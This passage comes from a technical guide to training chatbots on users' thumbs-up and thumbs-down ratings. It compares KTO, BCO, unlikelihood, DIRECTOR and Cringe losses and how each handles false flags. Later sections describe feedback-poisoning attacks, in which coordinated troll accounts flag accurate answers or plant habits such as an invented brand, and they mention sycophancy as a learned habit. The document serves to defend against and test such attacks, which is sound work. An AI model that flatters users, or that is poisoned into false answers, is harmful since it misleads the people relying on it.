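The weights λ_D and λ_U (lambda, for desirable and undesirable) set how much likes and flags count. The loss is the average of λ_D − v over the likes and λ_U − v over the flags, so training pushes every value v up.

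Suppose both weights are 1 and β is 0.1. Before training, r and z₀ are both zero, so every reply has a value of 0.5. Once the seafood reply is a quarter as likely as before training, its value is 0.53 if z₀ is still zero. The value can change much more for longer replies. If every token of a flagged 200-token reply becomes 10 percent less likely, r falls to −21 and the value rises to 0.89.

The reference point discourages crude solutions. If a change to the model raises both a liked reply's reward and z₀ by 5, the reply's value stays the same. To increase that value, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked reply from others.

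KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. People compare outcomes with a reference point, care less about each extra dollar as gains or losses grow, and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. KTO uses the reference point and the declining sensitivity to larger gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from money.

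### What one thumb does

The derivative of the loss shows how strongly each rating affects the model. Its weight is

λ × β × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)), where u = β × (r − z₀)

A thumbs-up raises the log-probability of the reply in proportion to this weight, and a thumbs-down lowers it. The update applies to the whole reply, so if a user flags a long answer because one dose is wrong, KTO also lowers the probability of the correct sentences around it. KTO does not use the reason the user picked from the menu.

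Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a β of 0.1 in most cases, less for a model that has already been trained on the same data, and up to 0.5 for one that is already very good. The *learning rate*, the size of each training step, matters more than any other setting. They suggest starting at 0.000005. Hugging Face advises staying at or below 0.000001 for most models when β is 0.1, which is a safer place to start when flags are noisy. If the rate is too high, rewards fall for liked replies as well as flagged ones, so a developer should track the average reward for each group separately.

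### Balancing likes and flags

If a dataset contains ten times as many flags as likes, the flags will dominate training unless the developer adjusts the weights. Let n_D be the number of likes and n_U the number of flags. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it is usually best to keep

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. BlenderBot 3's users left 51,338 likes and 55,798 flags. With λ_U set to 1, λ_D should be between 55,798/51,338 = 1.09 and 1.5 times that, or 1.63. Hugging Face recommends a maximum ratio of 4 to 3, which would lower the upper limit to 1.45.

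Filtering changes both counts, so the developer has to recalculate the weights afterward. Suppose a perfect filter removed every BlenderBot 3 rating that crowdworkers disagreed with. About 46,000 likes and 28,500 flags would remain, so λ_D should be between 0.62 and 0.93. If the developer kept the old minimum of 1.09, the ratio would be 1.76, and likes would count for too much. A developer who also weights users by reliability should add up the reliability weights instead of counting ratings.

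The rule gives likes at least as much total weight as flags, which is odd for a method based on a theory of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic replies, they think it may be better to give flags more total weight. That would suit flags that annotators have confirmed, but if the flags are unchecked, a higher λ_U also gives more weight to false ones.

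A developer may train only on thumbs-down ratings to avoid learning from trolls who give bad replies a thumbs-up. That developer can't follow the rule, because n_D, the number of desirable examples, is zero. Hugging Face reports that some KTO users have trained this way successfully, and advises a cautious learning rate.

### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on Pythia and Llama models, which are now old and have 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They split each pair of replies in public datasets into one liked reply and one flagged reply. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' replies with good replies from the datasets.

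KTO did about as well as DPO at every size when the models had first been fine-tuned on good replies. Without that fine-tuning, KTO did better on the three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

In a test closer to real thumbs data, the researchers discarded up to 90 percent of the liked replies, leaving most flagged replies without a partner. They raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and a seven-billion-parameter Llama model still did at least as well as one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

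In the other, they trained the model Mistral-7B on one reply per request, which cut the data by 72 percent. GPT-4 preferred its replies to those in the dataset 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for KTO on all the replies and 60.0 percent for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so KTO's lead over DPO with one reply per request could be chance. Human judges saw a larger gap between the two methods when KTO used all the replies, preferring KTO's answers to those in the dataset 72.9 percent of the time and DPO's 62.1 percent.

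These experiments show that KTO can learn from single ratings. They are weaker evidence that it can learn from users' thumbs, because the ratings came from existing preference datasets and the researchers didn't add any false flags.

### Likes and flags on different subjects

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for KTO, which improved the model only about half as much as DPO did on Anthropic's dataset of paired replies.

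Jung and colleagues also pointed out that a deployed chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down can come from different kinds of tasks. If the chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will be on writing and most thumbs-down on code. The model then has few examples of good code or bad writing to learn from. When they simulated this kind of imbalance, KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of three datasets.

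Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) makes two changes. It sets the reference point halfway between the average reward of liked replies and that of flagged replies. It also multiplies the weight of each flag by the ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs on similar requests. For example, the multiplier is 0.25 for coding requests if 20 percent of their thumbs are up, and 4 for writing requests if 80 percent are. In one test, the two changes together raised the share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-3.5's from 12.2 to 16.2 percent.

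The second change could help trolls, although Jung and colleagues didn't test this. If 90 helpers like an accurate answer and 10 trolls flag it, each flag gets a weight of 90/10 = 9, so the 10 flags count as much as the 90 likes. The method balances likes and flags on every subject, which cancels the advantage of an honest majority. A developer could limit the damage by capping the weights.

More recent comparisons have found that KTO and DPO perform similarly. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) drew the training examples for both methods from the same pool of programs, and the two methods' results differed by at most 0.012 on seven measures. It used tests to label programs as good or bad, so its labels were much less noisy than users' thumbs.

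*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to a model that refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing one token at a time. It uses the average reward of the batch as the reference point, which avoids the extra computation for mismatched replies. An automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original about 66 percent of the time on one dataset and 62 percent on another. Liked replies helped the model more than flagged ones.

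### How far KTO ignores false flags

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO copes well with noisy feedback because it largely ignores examples that the model finds very hard to fit, many of which may be mislabelled. The table shows this effect for β = 0.1 and λ = 1. For KTO, the gap is the difference between a reply's reward and z₀. For DPO, it is how much higher the model has come to rate the rejected reply than the preferred one.

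| Gap | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| 10 | 0.0197 | 0.0731 |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.0881 |
| 40 | 0.0018 | 0.0982 |

If a false flag contradicts most of what the model has learned, the flagged reply's reward may be far above z₀, and KTO then learns almost nothing from the flag. DPO instead gives a mislabelled pair more weight the more strongly the model's rewards contradict its label. BCO's loss has a similar shape to DPO's, so it lacks this advantage of KTO.

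However, this protection doesn't exist when training starts. This follows from KTO's formula, though Ethayarajh and colleagues don't report it. At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so r is zero for every reply and z₀ is also zero. Every flag therefore has the same weight, 0.025 × λ_U, whether it came from a troll or a helper.

KTO gives a troll's flag less weight as a hard example only if other ratings make the flagged reply, or replies like it, much more likely. On a subject with few honest ratings, nothing makes the reply more likely, so its reward falls, as the troll intended. The flag eventually loses weight because the model has already learned from it.

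Short replies get the least protection from false flags because their probability has less room to rise before it reaches 1. If a brief refusal has a probability of 0.02 under the reference model, its reward can't exceed log(1/0.02) = 3.9. With z₀ at zero, that maximum reward would reduce the weight of a false flag only from 0.025 to 0.024. The flag would therefore still affect training, though likes from helpers can outweigh it.

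This fits Hillel and colleagues' finding that feedback poisoning works under KTO. They suggest that their attack benefits from prompts on which the implied reward starts near zero, but by the derivation above, it starts there on every prompt. The choice of prompt probably matters because the prompt has to get the chatbot to produce the false statement sometimes, while leaving room for training to make the statement more likely.

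A developer can reduce the influence of doubtful flags from the start by giving each rating its own weight, λ, based on the user's reliability. Ethayarajh and colleagues used only two weights but noted that more complex schemes are possible.

### Random errors and targeted ones

There is a stronger argument that KTO tolerates random errors. A loss is *symmetric* if the penalties for a label and its opposite always add up to the same number. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, proved that with such a loss, randomly reversed labels don't change which reward function fits pairs of replies best, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. KTO's loss is symmetric when λ_D and λ_U are equal, because σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1.

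At the start of training on single thumbs, every rating has the same weight, so the effect of wrong ratings is easy to calculate. Suppose users wrongly flag a share *a* of the good replies they rate. The likes push these replies up with a strength of 1 − *a* and the flags push them down with a strength of *a*, so the net push up is 1 − 2*a*. If users wrongly like a share *b* of the bad replies they rate, the net push down on those replies is 1 − 2*b*.

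For BlenderBot 3, *a* was about 0.37 and *b* about 0.16. KTO would therefore push good replies up at 26 percent of full strength and bad ones down at 68 percent, so training would do much more to suppress bad replies than to encourage good ones. Setting λ_D to about 1.53 would bring both to 59 percent. That weight is within the range from the class-balance rule and matches Natarajan and colleagues' correction, under which a flag counts about 65 percent as much as a like.

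By the same calculation, this doesn't stop a targeted attack. If trolls flag 90 percent of the good answers about one politician, the net push is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and KTO suppresses those answers at 80 percent of full strength. Nishimori and colleagues extend their proof to unequal error rates by swapping the two replies in a pair, but a developer can't do that with a single thumb, which rates only one reply.

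Much of the work on noise-robust training is also about pairs. *PORT* (2026) lists versions of DPO that soften the labels, filter out doubtful pairs or give them less weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the expected effect of reversed labels. It estimates that 5 to 20 percent of labels are wrong in most real annotation. About 49 percent of BlenderBot 3's flags were wrong.

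Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, offer a correction for single ratings. They wanted a model to imitate one user's writing, so they treated that user's texts as liked and other people's as flagged. But other people's texts also contain plenty that the user would approve of. If a share α of the flagged set is really good, the corrected loss for flags is

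(average flag loss on the flagged set − α × average flag loss on the liked set) / (1 − α)

with a minimum of zero. The second term estimates how much of the flagged set's loss comes from good texts, and subtracting it leaves the loss from the bad ones. Their method did better than both KTO and BCO at personalisation.

A chatbot developer could try this method with α set to about 0.49 for flags like BlenderBot 3's. The method assumes that falsely flagged replies resemble liked ones. That is plausible for replies flagged by accident, but not for refusals, which people often flag and seldom like, or for replies on a subject that trolls have targeted.

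### When ratings contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved a result about disagreement. Suppose a request has two possible replies, A and B, and a share *p* of people, more than half, prefer A. With DPO, the best solution still makes B the likelier reply if

p^(1/β) × (reference probability of A) < (1 − p)^(1/β) × (reference probability of B)

With β at 0.1 and a 60 percent majority for A, this happens only if the reference model was more than (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely to write B as A. With a 51 percent majority, a ratio of about 1.5 is enough. In both cases, KTO's update raises the probability of A relative to B, as long as λ_D and λ_U are equal.

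Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has the better worst case. But the result for DPO describes where training ends, while the result for KTO gives only the direction of an update, so KTO's training might stop before A overtakes B. The proof also doesn't cover unequal weights, which the class-balance rule often requires.

Following the majority can override honest users with unpopular views, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

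### Hard but correct flags

KTO can also ignore correct feedback that is hard to learn. If a pharmacist flags a wrong dose in answers that most users like, the likes raise the answers' rewards, and the pharmacist's flags then carry less weight in training, just as a troll's would.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk. At a β of 0.01, a gap of 40 reduces a flag's weight only from 0.0025 to 0.0024, so the pharmacist's flags keep nearly all their influence, but so do a troll's flags on good answers that many people like. If annotators with medical training confirm the pharmacist's flags, the developer can raise λ for those examples and remove the mistaken likes instead of lowering β.

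## Other ways to train against disliked replies, and how they fail

A thumbs-down identifies a reply to avoid but, unlike a thumbs-up, doesn't give the chatbot one to imitate. There may be thousands of other ways to answer the same message, and the flag doesn't show which are any good. With KTO, as with most other methods that make a flagged reply less likely, the chatbot has to learn that from the rest of the training data.

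Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers for someone who wants a film about the sea. It recommends *Jaws* 30 percent of the time, invents a film that doesn't exist 60 percent of the time and talks about seafood 10 percent of the time. A user flags the seafood answer. To keep the example simple, assume the chatbot has one adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. The plainest negative update lowers the log-probability of the flagged answer. One step of size η (eta) changes the scores like this:

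flagged answer: score falls by η × (1 − its probability)

any other answer: score rises by η × its probability

With η at 1, the updated chatbot talks about seafood 3 percent of the time, recommends *Jaws* 26 percent of the time and invents a film 71 percent of the time. The update nearly removed the seafood answer, but it made the other bad answer more common and the good one less common. The most likely answer gets the biggest boost, whether or not it is good. Real training steps are much smaller, but they push the probabilities in the same directions.

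### Leaving the reply out

The mildest response to a flag is to leave the reply out of the data that the chatbot learns to imitate. A false flag then removes only one good example, but trolls could still remove the good answers on an obscure subject.

The benefit is also small, because BlenderBot 3's users missed most of the bad replies. Removing the flagged ones would lower the share of bad replies by less than one percentage point. The method is more useful when a reward model has labelled every reply.

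Training only on good replies is stable, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) points out that it keeps the model close to whatever produced those replies, and that there may be few good replies to learn from on hard problems.

### Unlikelihood training

*Unlikelihood training* penalises a model for giving a high probability to a particular token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, developed it to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always chose the likeliest next token, 43 percent of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. For an unwanted token with probability *p*, the loss is

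−log(1 − p)

This loss is 2.30 when the token has a 90 percent chance, 0.11 at 10 percent and 0.01 at 1 percent, and it can't fall below zero. Its push on the token's score is proportional to the token's probability, *p*, so it fades as the token becomes rare. The plain update in the film example pushes harder as the token becomes rare, and at 1 percent its push is 99 times as strong as this loss's.

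*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to whole replies. The researchers train normally on good replies, penalise every token of a reply labelled bad, and multiply the penalty by a weight, α, before adding the two losses. In a test on long answers to questions, penalising repetition cut repeated phrases by 91 percent and brought the answers closer to human-written ones. Only very high values of α made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

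Like KTO, this method penalises the correct parts of a reply along with the faulty ones.

### Steering with a classifier

DIRECTOR leaves the model's ordinary predictions in place and corrects them as it writes. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, added a second output to a language model, a classifier that estimates for each possible next token whether it would lead to a good or a bad reply. The chatbot then chooses its next token with probability proportional to

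P(token under the language model) × P(good, according to the classifier)^γ

Suppose the language model gives "shrimp" a 60 percent chance and "Jaws" 40 percent, while the classifier rates them 0.1 and 0.9. The chances become 14 and 86 percent with γ (gamma) at 1, and 33 and 67 percent with γ at 0.5. The developer can change γ after training, which helps if the flags turn out to be worse than expected.

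DIRECTOR gave safe replies to 90.3 percent of toxic messages, compared with 60.7 percent for the original 400-million-parameter chatbot. In ordinary conversation, its replies matched human ones almost as well as the original's did. It took about 0.3 seconds per reply instead of 0.2. Human judges compared 150 pairs of replies and preferred DIRECTOR's 67 times and the original's 17 times.

Setting γ to zero wouldn't fully undo the training, though, because the classifier and the language model share most of their parameters. When Arora and colleagues froze the language model, safety fell to 77.5 percent. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from changes to the shared parameters, and those changes remain whatever the value of γ.

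### The Cringe loss

Meta used the *Cringe loss* to train BlenderBot 3x. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, designed it to contrast each token of a disliked reply with a token that the model might have used instead. At each position, the method takes the model's most likely tokens, leaves out the disliked one and picks one of the others at random, favouring the likelier ones. If *s⁻* is the model's score for the disliked token and *s⁺* its score for the alternative, the loss is

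log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

Training lowers the first score and raises the second. If the disliked token's score is higher by 1, the loss is 1.31. Once it is lower by 4, the loss is 0.02 and barely changes either score. As with unlikelihood, the developer adds this loss, multiplied by a weight α, to ordinary training on good replies.

The method can also run in rounds, where the trained model writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and the developer adds them to the data and retrains the model. The table gives the results of three tests. The first two used a 400-million-parameter chatbot, and the third used BlenderBot 2 and conversations in which crowdworkers had marked each reply good or bad.

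| Method | Safe replies to toxic messages | Replies without contradictions | Word overlap with human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative training | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 94.7% | 16.8 |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| Cringe, several rounds | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

The 99.9 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because the classifier used to score the final replies had also labelled the training replies between rounds. The method also did well when scored with a separate safety tool. In the crowdworker test, the closest to thumbs data, Cringe beat unlikelihood by only 0.3 points. On topics missing from the training data, extra rounds made Cringe slightly worse.

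Adolphs and colleagues state two assumptions that matter for a public chatbot: nobody has mislabelled replies on purpose, and the model is already good enough that its own likely tokens are sensible alternatives. In the film example, the most likely alternative to the seafood answer was an invented film, so the Cringe loss would usually have promoted that.

### What disliked replies added to BlenderBot 3x

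A more direct way to supply the missing answer is to replace the bad reply with a better one and train the model on the better reply as usual. Xu and colleagues tested this method along with the Cringe loss on the three-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3.

They first measured the effect of adding disliked replies to liked ones, using their reward model's labels. Training only on replies labelled good gave a reward-model score of 90.3 percent and a word overlap of 16.64 with expert replies. Adding the replies labelled bad, with the Cringe loss, barely changed the reward-model score, at 90.4 percent, but raised word overlap to 17.48. The original model's overlap was 16.52, so most of the improvement on that measure came from adding the bad replies. Word overlap deserves at least as much weight as the reward-model score, because the reward model also supplied the training labels. Disliked replies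 therefore seem to have been worth using, though the gain was modest.

Safety training produced much larger differences. Xu and colleagues used a classifier to find the chatbot's unsafe replies, then tried several ways of training on them. The last column covers the most hostile conversations.

| Added to training | Reward-model score | Word overlap | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 90.4% | 17.48 | 59.8% |
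| Penalise unsafe replies | 71.3% | 12.27 | 64.8% |
| Replace them with one fixed safe reply | 39.7% | 13.82 | 99.4% |
| Replace them with varied safe replies | 87.7% | 15.59 | 99.4% |
| Varied safe replies, penalised in safe conversations | 90.4% | 17.18 | 99.6% |
| The same, and penalise unsafe replies | 88.8% | 17.35 | 99.8% |

Penalising unsafe replies alone made the chatbot much worse and hardly any safer than the original model. It often wrote incoherent messages, perhaps because it had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects.

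The fixed safe reply told the user that the subject seemed sensitive and suggested changing it. This taught the chatbot what to say in hostile conversations, but the chatbot also began saying it in harmless ones. The researchers varied the reply by inserting a person or thing the user had mentioned into one of several templates, so that the model could connect the reply to the subject. This helped, but the chatbot still changed the subject too often.

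They fixed this with a negative update, adding the subject-changing reply to conversations in which nothing was wrong and penalising it there. The same kind of loss that had failed on unsafe replies worked well here. One likely reason is that the chatbot was overusing the penalised reply. The developers also knew the reply was wrong in those conversations, and the training data contained plenty of good replies to similar messages.

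The figures above 99 percent are limited as evidence because the classifier that found the unsafe replies also graded the results, and a templated message is easy to recognise as safe. Changing the subject would count as a success by this measure, even though it would be a poor response to someone who mentions abuse because they need help.

### Why negative updates go wrong

The plain negative update has no natural stopping point. Cutting a reply's probability from 2 percent to 0.02 percent lowers the loss by 4.6, and so does cutting it again to 0.0002 percent, although no user would notice the second cut. Training can therefore keep changing the model's parameters long after the fault has gone.

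Le Roux and colleagues showed the effect by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics problems. They used a fixed set of answers and trained the model to make the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. With the plain update, accuracy fell substantially as the model moved away from the version that had written the answers. DPO did better than the plain update but much worse than their own method.

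#### Replies the model no longer gives

Old flags make this worse. The next table repeats the film example with different starting probabilities for the seafood answer. In each case, the invented film starts out twice as likely as *Jaws*, and the developer takes one training step of the same size.

| Seafood answer | *Jaws* | Invented film |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 31% | 17% → 20% | 33% → 48% |
| 10% → 3% | 30% → 26% | 60% → 71% |
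| 1% → 0.2% | 33% → 26% | 66% → 73% |

When the chatbot often talks about seafood, *Jaws* gains a little from the update. When it almost never does, the update has almost nothing to remove, and *Jaws* loses seven points. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*, because probability moves from unlikely replies to the one that was already most likely. Developers who train a new model on complaints about an old one will often face the case in the bottom row.

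The effect of one disliked reply is weak, but the effects of thousands add up. In experiments in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, long training with DPO lowered the probability of both liked and disliked replies. That probability moved to whichever token was already most likely at each point, and some outputs turned into loops, including one in which the chatbot thanked the user again and again.

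*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing to directions of high curvature in the loss, along which negative updates make errors grow quickly. It proposes training that favours solutions where small parameter changes have little effect on the loss, and applies this only to the model's output layer to save computation.

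#### Liked replies that lose probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues found that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can make a model more likely to give the opposite of the preferred answer. They used DPO to train small models on a single question with one-word answers. When "No" was preferred and "Never" rejected, one model's probability of answering "No" fell from 85 to 1 percent, and its probability of answering "Yes" rose sharply.

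DPO can make both answers less likely because its loss depends only on their relative probability. If the probability of "Never" falls faster than that of "No", the loss improves even though both are falling. The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred reply to an unsafe request was a refusal. The model's refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They prevented this drop by removing the pairs whose two replies had the most similar internal representations in the model. This worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred replies.

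Users rate one reply at a time rather than comparing pairs, but a similar conflict could arise if one user likes a refusal and another flags a refusal with slightly different wording. It could also arise if a developer corrects one number in a flagged answer and uses the two versions as a DPO pair.

#### How far the squeezing explanation goes

The squeezing calculation covers a single negative update, while most training mixes negative and positive ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* notes that the positive and negative updates cancel when a liked and a disliked token follow exactly the same text. They cancel less and less after the two replies diverge, so the squeezing can still build up.

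Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the effect of one update is a poor guide to the effect of a whole training run. They measured whether the positive and negative parts of each DPO update moved a model towards the replies it would give once training had finished. On new questions similar to the training ones, the negative part at first moved the model away from those replies and later towards them. Removing the negative part early in training still made the final model worse, so it had been useful as a restraint.

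Evidence from BlenderBot 3x and from Wang and colleagues suggests that negative updates can help if positive training accompanies them, but neither study supports training on flags alone.

### Keeping negative updates under control

A developer's first protection is a loss that fades once the reply has become rare. Unlikelihood, Cringe and KTO all have this property. So does *negative preference optimization*, or NPO, which developers use to make models forget harmful or private text. It drops the preferred reply from DPO's loss and leaves

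−log σ(−β × r)

where *r* is the implied reward of the unwanted reply. The push is proportional to σ(β × r). With β at 0.1, it falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.11 once every token of a 200-token reply has become 10 percent less likely.

The method in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* fades faster. Good replies always count fully, while each bad reply gets the weight

min(1, probability now / probability when written)

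If the probability of the seafood answer has fallen from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, its weight is 0.25. Long replies are a problem because small changes in the probabilities of many tokens multiply. The 200-token reply above would have a weight of less than one in a billion, even though the chatbot might still make the same mistake in slightly different words.

The developer can avoid that problem by having the current model answer the flagged message again, labelling the new answers and training against those that are still bad. The extra rounds for BlenderBot 3x worked this way, except that a reward model labelled the answers. From the second round, Xu and colleagues used a label only if its estimated probability of being right was above 80 percent.

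If fresh replies aren't available, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* suggests training the model to imitate both the liked and the disliked replies before running DPO. The disliked replies are then no longer rare, so making them less likely does less harm elsewhere. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's replies beat those of an ordinary DPO model in 69 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 percent of those judged by Claude. The method is unsuitable for dangerous replies, because DPO may not fully undo the imitation training.

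#### Anchors and floors

Developers can also penalise drift from the reference model. In the film example, this penalty would limit both the rise in the invented film's probability and the fall in that of *Jaws*. Le Roux and colleagues object that the penalty slows learning, adds another setting to tune and works partly by ignoring the bad replies. For thumbs data, slower learning is acceptable, given how many flags are wrong.

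Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, use no reference model. Their loss for pairs of replies has three parts:

- an anchor, which rewards the model for keeping the liked reply likely
- a floor, which penalises it for making any token of the disliked reply too unlikely
- a capped margin, which stops pushing the two replies apart once the gap between their log-probabilities reaches 1.5

The floor is there because disliked replies usually contain plenty of correct grammar and sound reasoning. For a token with probability *p*, it is proportional to

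softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5

where softplus is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative numbers and rises steadily for positive ones. The penalty starts to climb when a token's probability falls below about 29 percent. SLIME did better than DPO on standard tests with three models of three to four billion parameters. But the floor protects faulty tokens as well as sound ones, so it would be a poor choice where a single word does the harm, such as a setting that switches off a security check.

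#### Small weights

The weight on negative updates should start small. Adolphs and colleagues found that removing one fault sometimes made ordinary conversation worse, and that a lower α or fewer rounds limited the damage. Wang and colleagues got better results with a version of DPO that starts with only positive updates and gradually shifts to negative ones. However, they used public preference data rather than users' thumbs ratings, and ending with only negative updates would be risky when half the flags are false.

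### What a false flag does

These controls limit how far training lowers the probability of a flagged reply, but none of them separates false flags from correct ones.

Unlikelihood and Cringe also push hardest against the tokens the model rates most probable. Suppose a chatbot is naming the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a 95 percent chance and "Sydney" 4 percent. A troll flags the correct answer. If the Cringe loss picks "Sydney" as the alternative, it lowers the score of "Canberra" and raises the score of "Sydney" by the same amount, with a strength of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.04) = 0.96. If a helper flags "Sydney" and the alternative is "Canberra", the strength is only 0.04, about 1/24 of the troll's.

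KTO gives a correct flag and a false one equal weight at first, and may later discount the false one. The Cringe loss gives the false flag more weight from the first step, at least on facts the model already knows. This matters because about half of the flags on BlenderBot 3's replies were false.

Refusals are especially vulnerable. When a chatbot has written "I" and is about to write "can't", one of the most likely alternatives is "can". A user who flags a proper refusal could therefore cause the Cringe loss to promote the first word of a harmful answer. Razin and colleagues saw probability shift to harmful answers even though their training data favoured refusals, so a developer can't count on the chatbot harmlessly switching to another polite refusal.

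### Which flags deserve a negative update

The safest way to use most correct flags is to write a better reply and train on it. If a flag is wrong, training on a rewrite adds one mediocre example, while a negative update makes a good answer less likely and an unchecked one more likely. The following procedure reserves negative updates for the cases where they are most likely to help.

1. Set aside flags from users whom the filter rejected, and flags on text that the model didn't write, such as a message from a separate safety system.
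2. Have a vetted annotator judge the reply, with the conversation and any comment from the user. If the reply was good, never train against it. If nobody qualified can check it, leave the reply out of training.
3. Have the current model answer the same message ten times. If it makes the mistake in 20 percent of its answers, there is an 89 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For dangerous faults, 60 tries give a 95 percent chance of catching a mistake that occurs in 5 percent of answers. If the fault doesn't come back, keep the message as a test question.
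4. If the fault does come back, get a better reply from an annotator or a stronger model, have someone check it, and train on it as a good example.
5. Add a negative update only if the model still makes the mistake often and the training data includes good replies to similar messages. Penalise the fresh answers instead of the old one and, where the annotator can mark the faulty words, penalise only those.
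6. Start with a small weight. Raise it only while the fault is becoming rarer and a separate set of good replies is keeping its probability.

The table applies these steps to some typical flags.

| Flagged reply | What the checks find | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Seafood answer to a question about sea films | Bad, and the model still gives it now and then | Rewrite |
| Refusal to help break into a neighbour's wifi | Correct | Add it to the good examples |
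| Refusal to explain how to reset the user's own router | Needless, and the model does it often | Rewrite, plus a negative update on refusals of similar harmless requests |
| Insult from an earlier version of the chatbot | Bad, but the current model doesn't repeat it | None, but keep the message for testing |
| Pasta recipe with cheese, flagged by a vegan | Good for most people who would ask | None, except to personalise that user's replies |
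| Long medical answer with one wrong dose | Bad in one place | Train on the corrected answer alone, because the two versions are too similar to use as a pair |
| Accurate answer about a politician, flagged by 50 accounts | Good | None, and check other recent flags on that politician |

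## Checking the model before and after release

A chatbot can get worse even if its developer handles every thumbs-down carefully, because the updates interact with one another and with the rest of training. The finished model therefore needs its own tests, most of which shouldn't rely on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

### A twin trained without the flags

The most direct test is to train a second model, a *twin*, that learns nothing from flags but is otherwise the same. If annotators rewrote 5,000 flagged replies for the main model, the twin should get 5,000 rewrites of randomly chosen replies, so that the comparison doesn't partly measure the value of having more good examples. Training runs also differ somewhat by chance, so it helps to train several small pairs of models before a full-sized pair.

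Without a twin, a developer may blame the flags for a fault that was already there. One such fault may be *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose training is fully public, and found that it arises mainly before the models learn from people's preferences. Flags could still strengthen the habit. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve people's well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval. Comparing the model with its twin would show how much the flags had added.

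Before training, the developer should set aside a random group of users and exclude all their data from both models. Annotators can then judge the two models' replies to those users' messages without knowing which model wrote which. Suppose they judge 1,000 pairs of replies, and in 100 pairs only one reply is good. If the model trained on flags wrote 60 of those good replies and the other model wrote 40, its share of good replies is two percentage points higher. But if the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. Detecting harm on a single subject requires extra messages on that subject.

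### Adding trolls on purpose

Comparing the model with a twin measures the effect of the flags that users happened to leave. To find out what a determined attacker could do, the developer can add simulated trolls to a copy of the log and run it through the whole process, including filters, weights, caps and training.

To test how many false flags the system can withstand, the developer should choose a harmless target, such as a true but obscure fact about a beetle. The developer might add 50, 200 and 1,000 false flags on accurate answers about it to three copies of the feedback log, and train a model on each. If the original model answers accurately 90 percent of the time and the new ones do so 89, 86 and 35 percent of the time, the system can withstand 200 false flags but not 1,000. If each account submits ten flags, it can withstand 20 such accounts but not 100.

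A filter that removes 90 percent of 1,000 false flags leaves 100, which may still be enough to change the model's answer. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so the test should vary that number directly, as well as measure how many false flags the filter catches.

The simulated trolls should also behave differently from one another. Some can flag everything, as in SafetyMix, while others build up good records first and then all flag the same answer. Their designers should know how the filter works, since a real attacker may work it out. One group should try to plant a habit, such as recommending an invented brand, because habits seem easier to plant than facts. The developer should also run the defences on a log with no added trolls to see how many honest flags they discard. The developer should never give users a model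 poisoned in these tests.

### Behaviours that flags tend to distort

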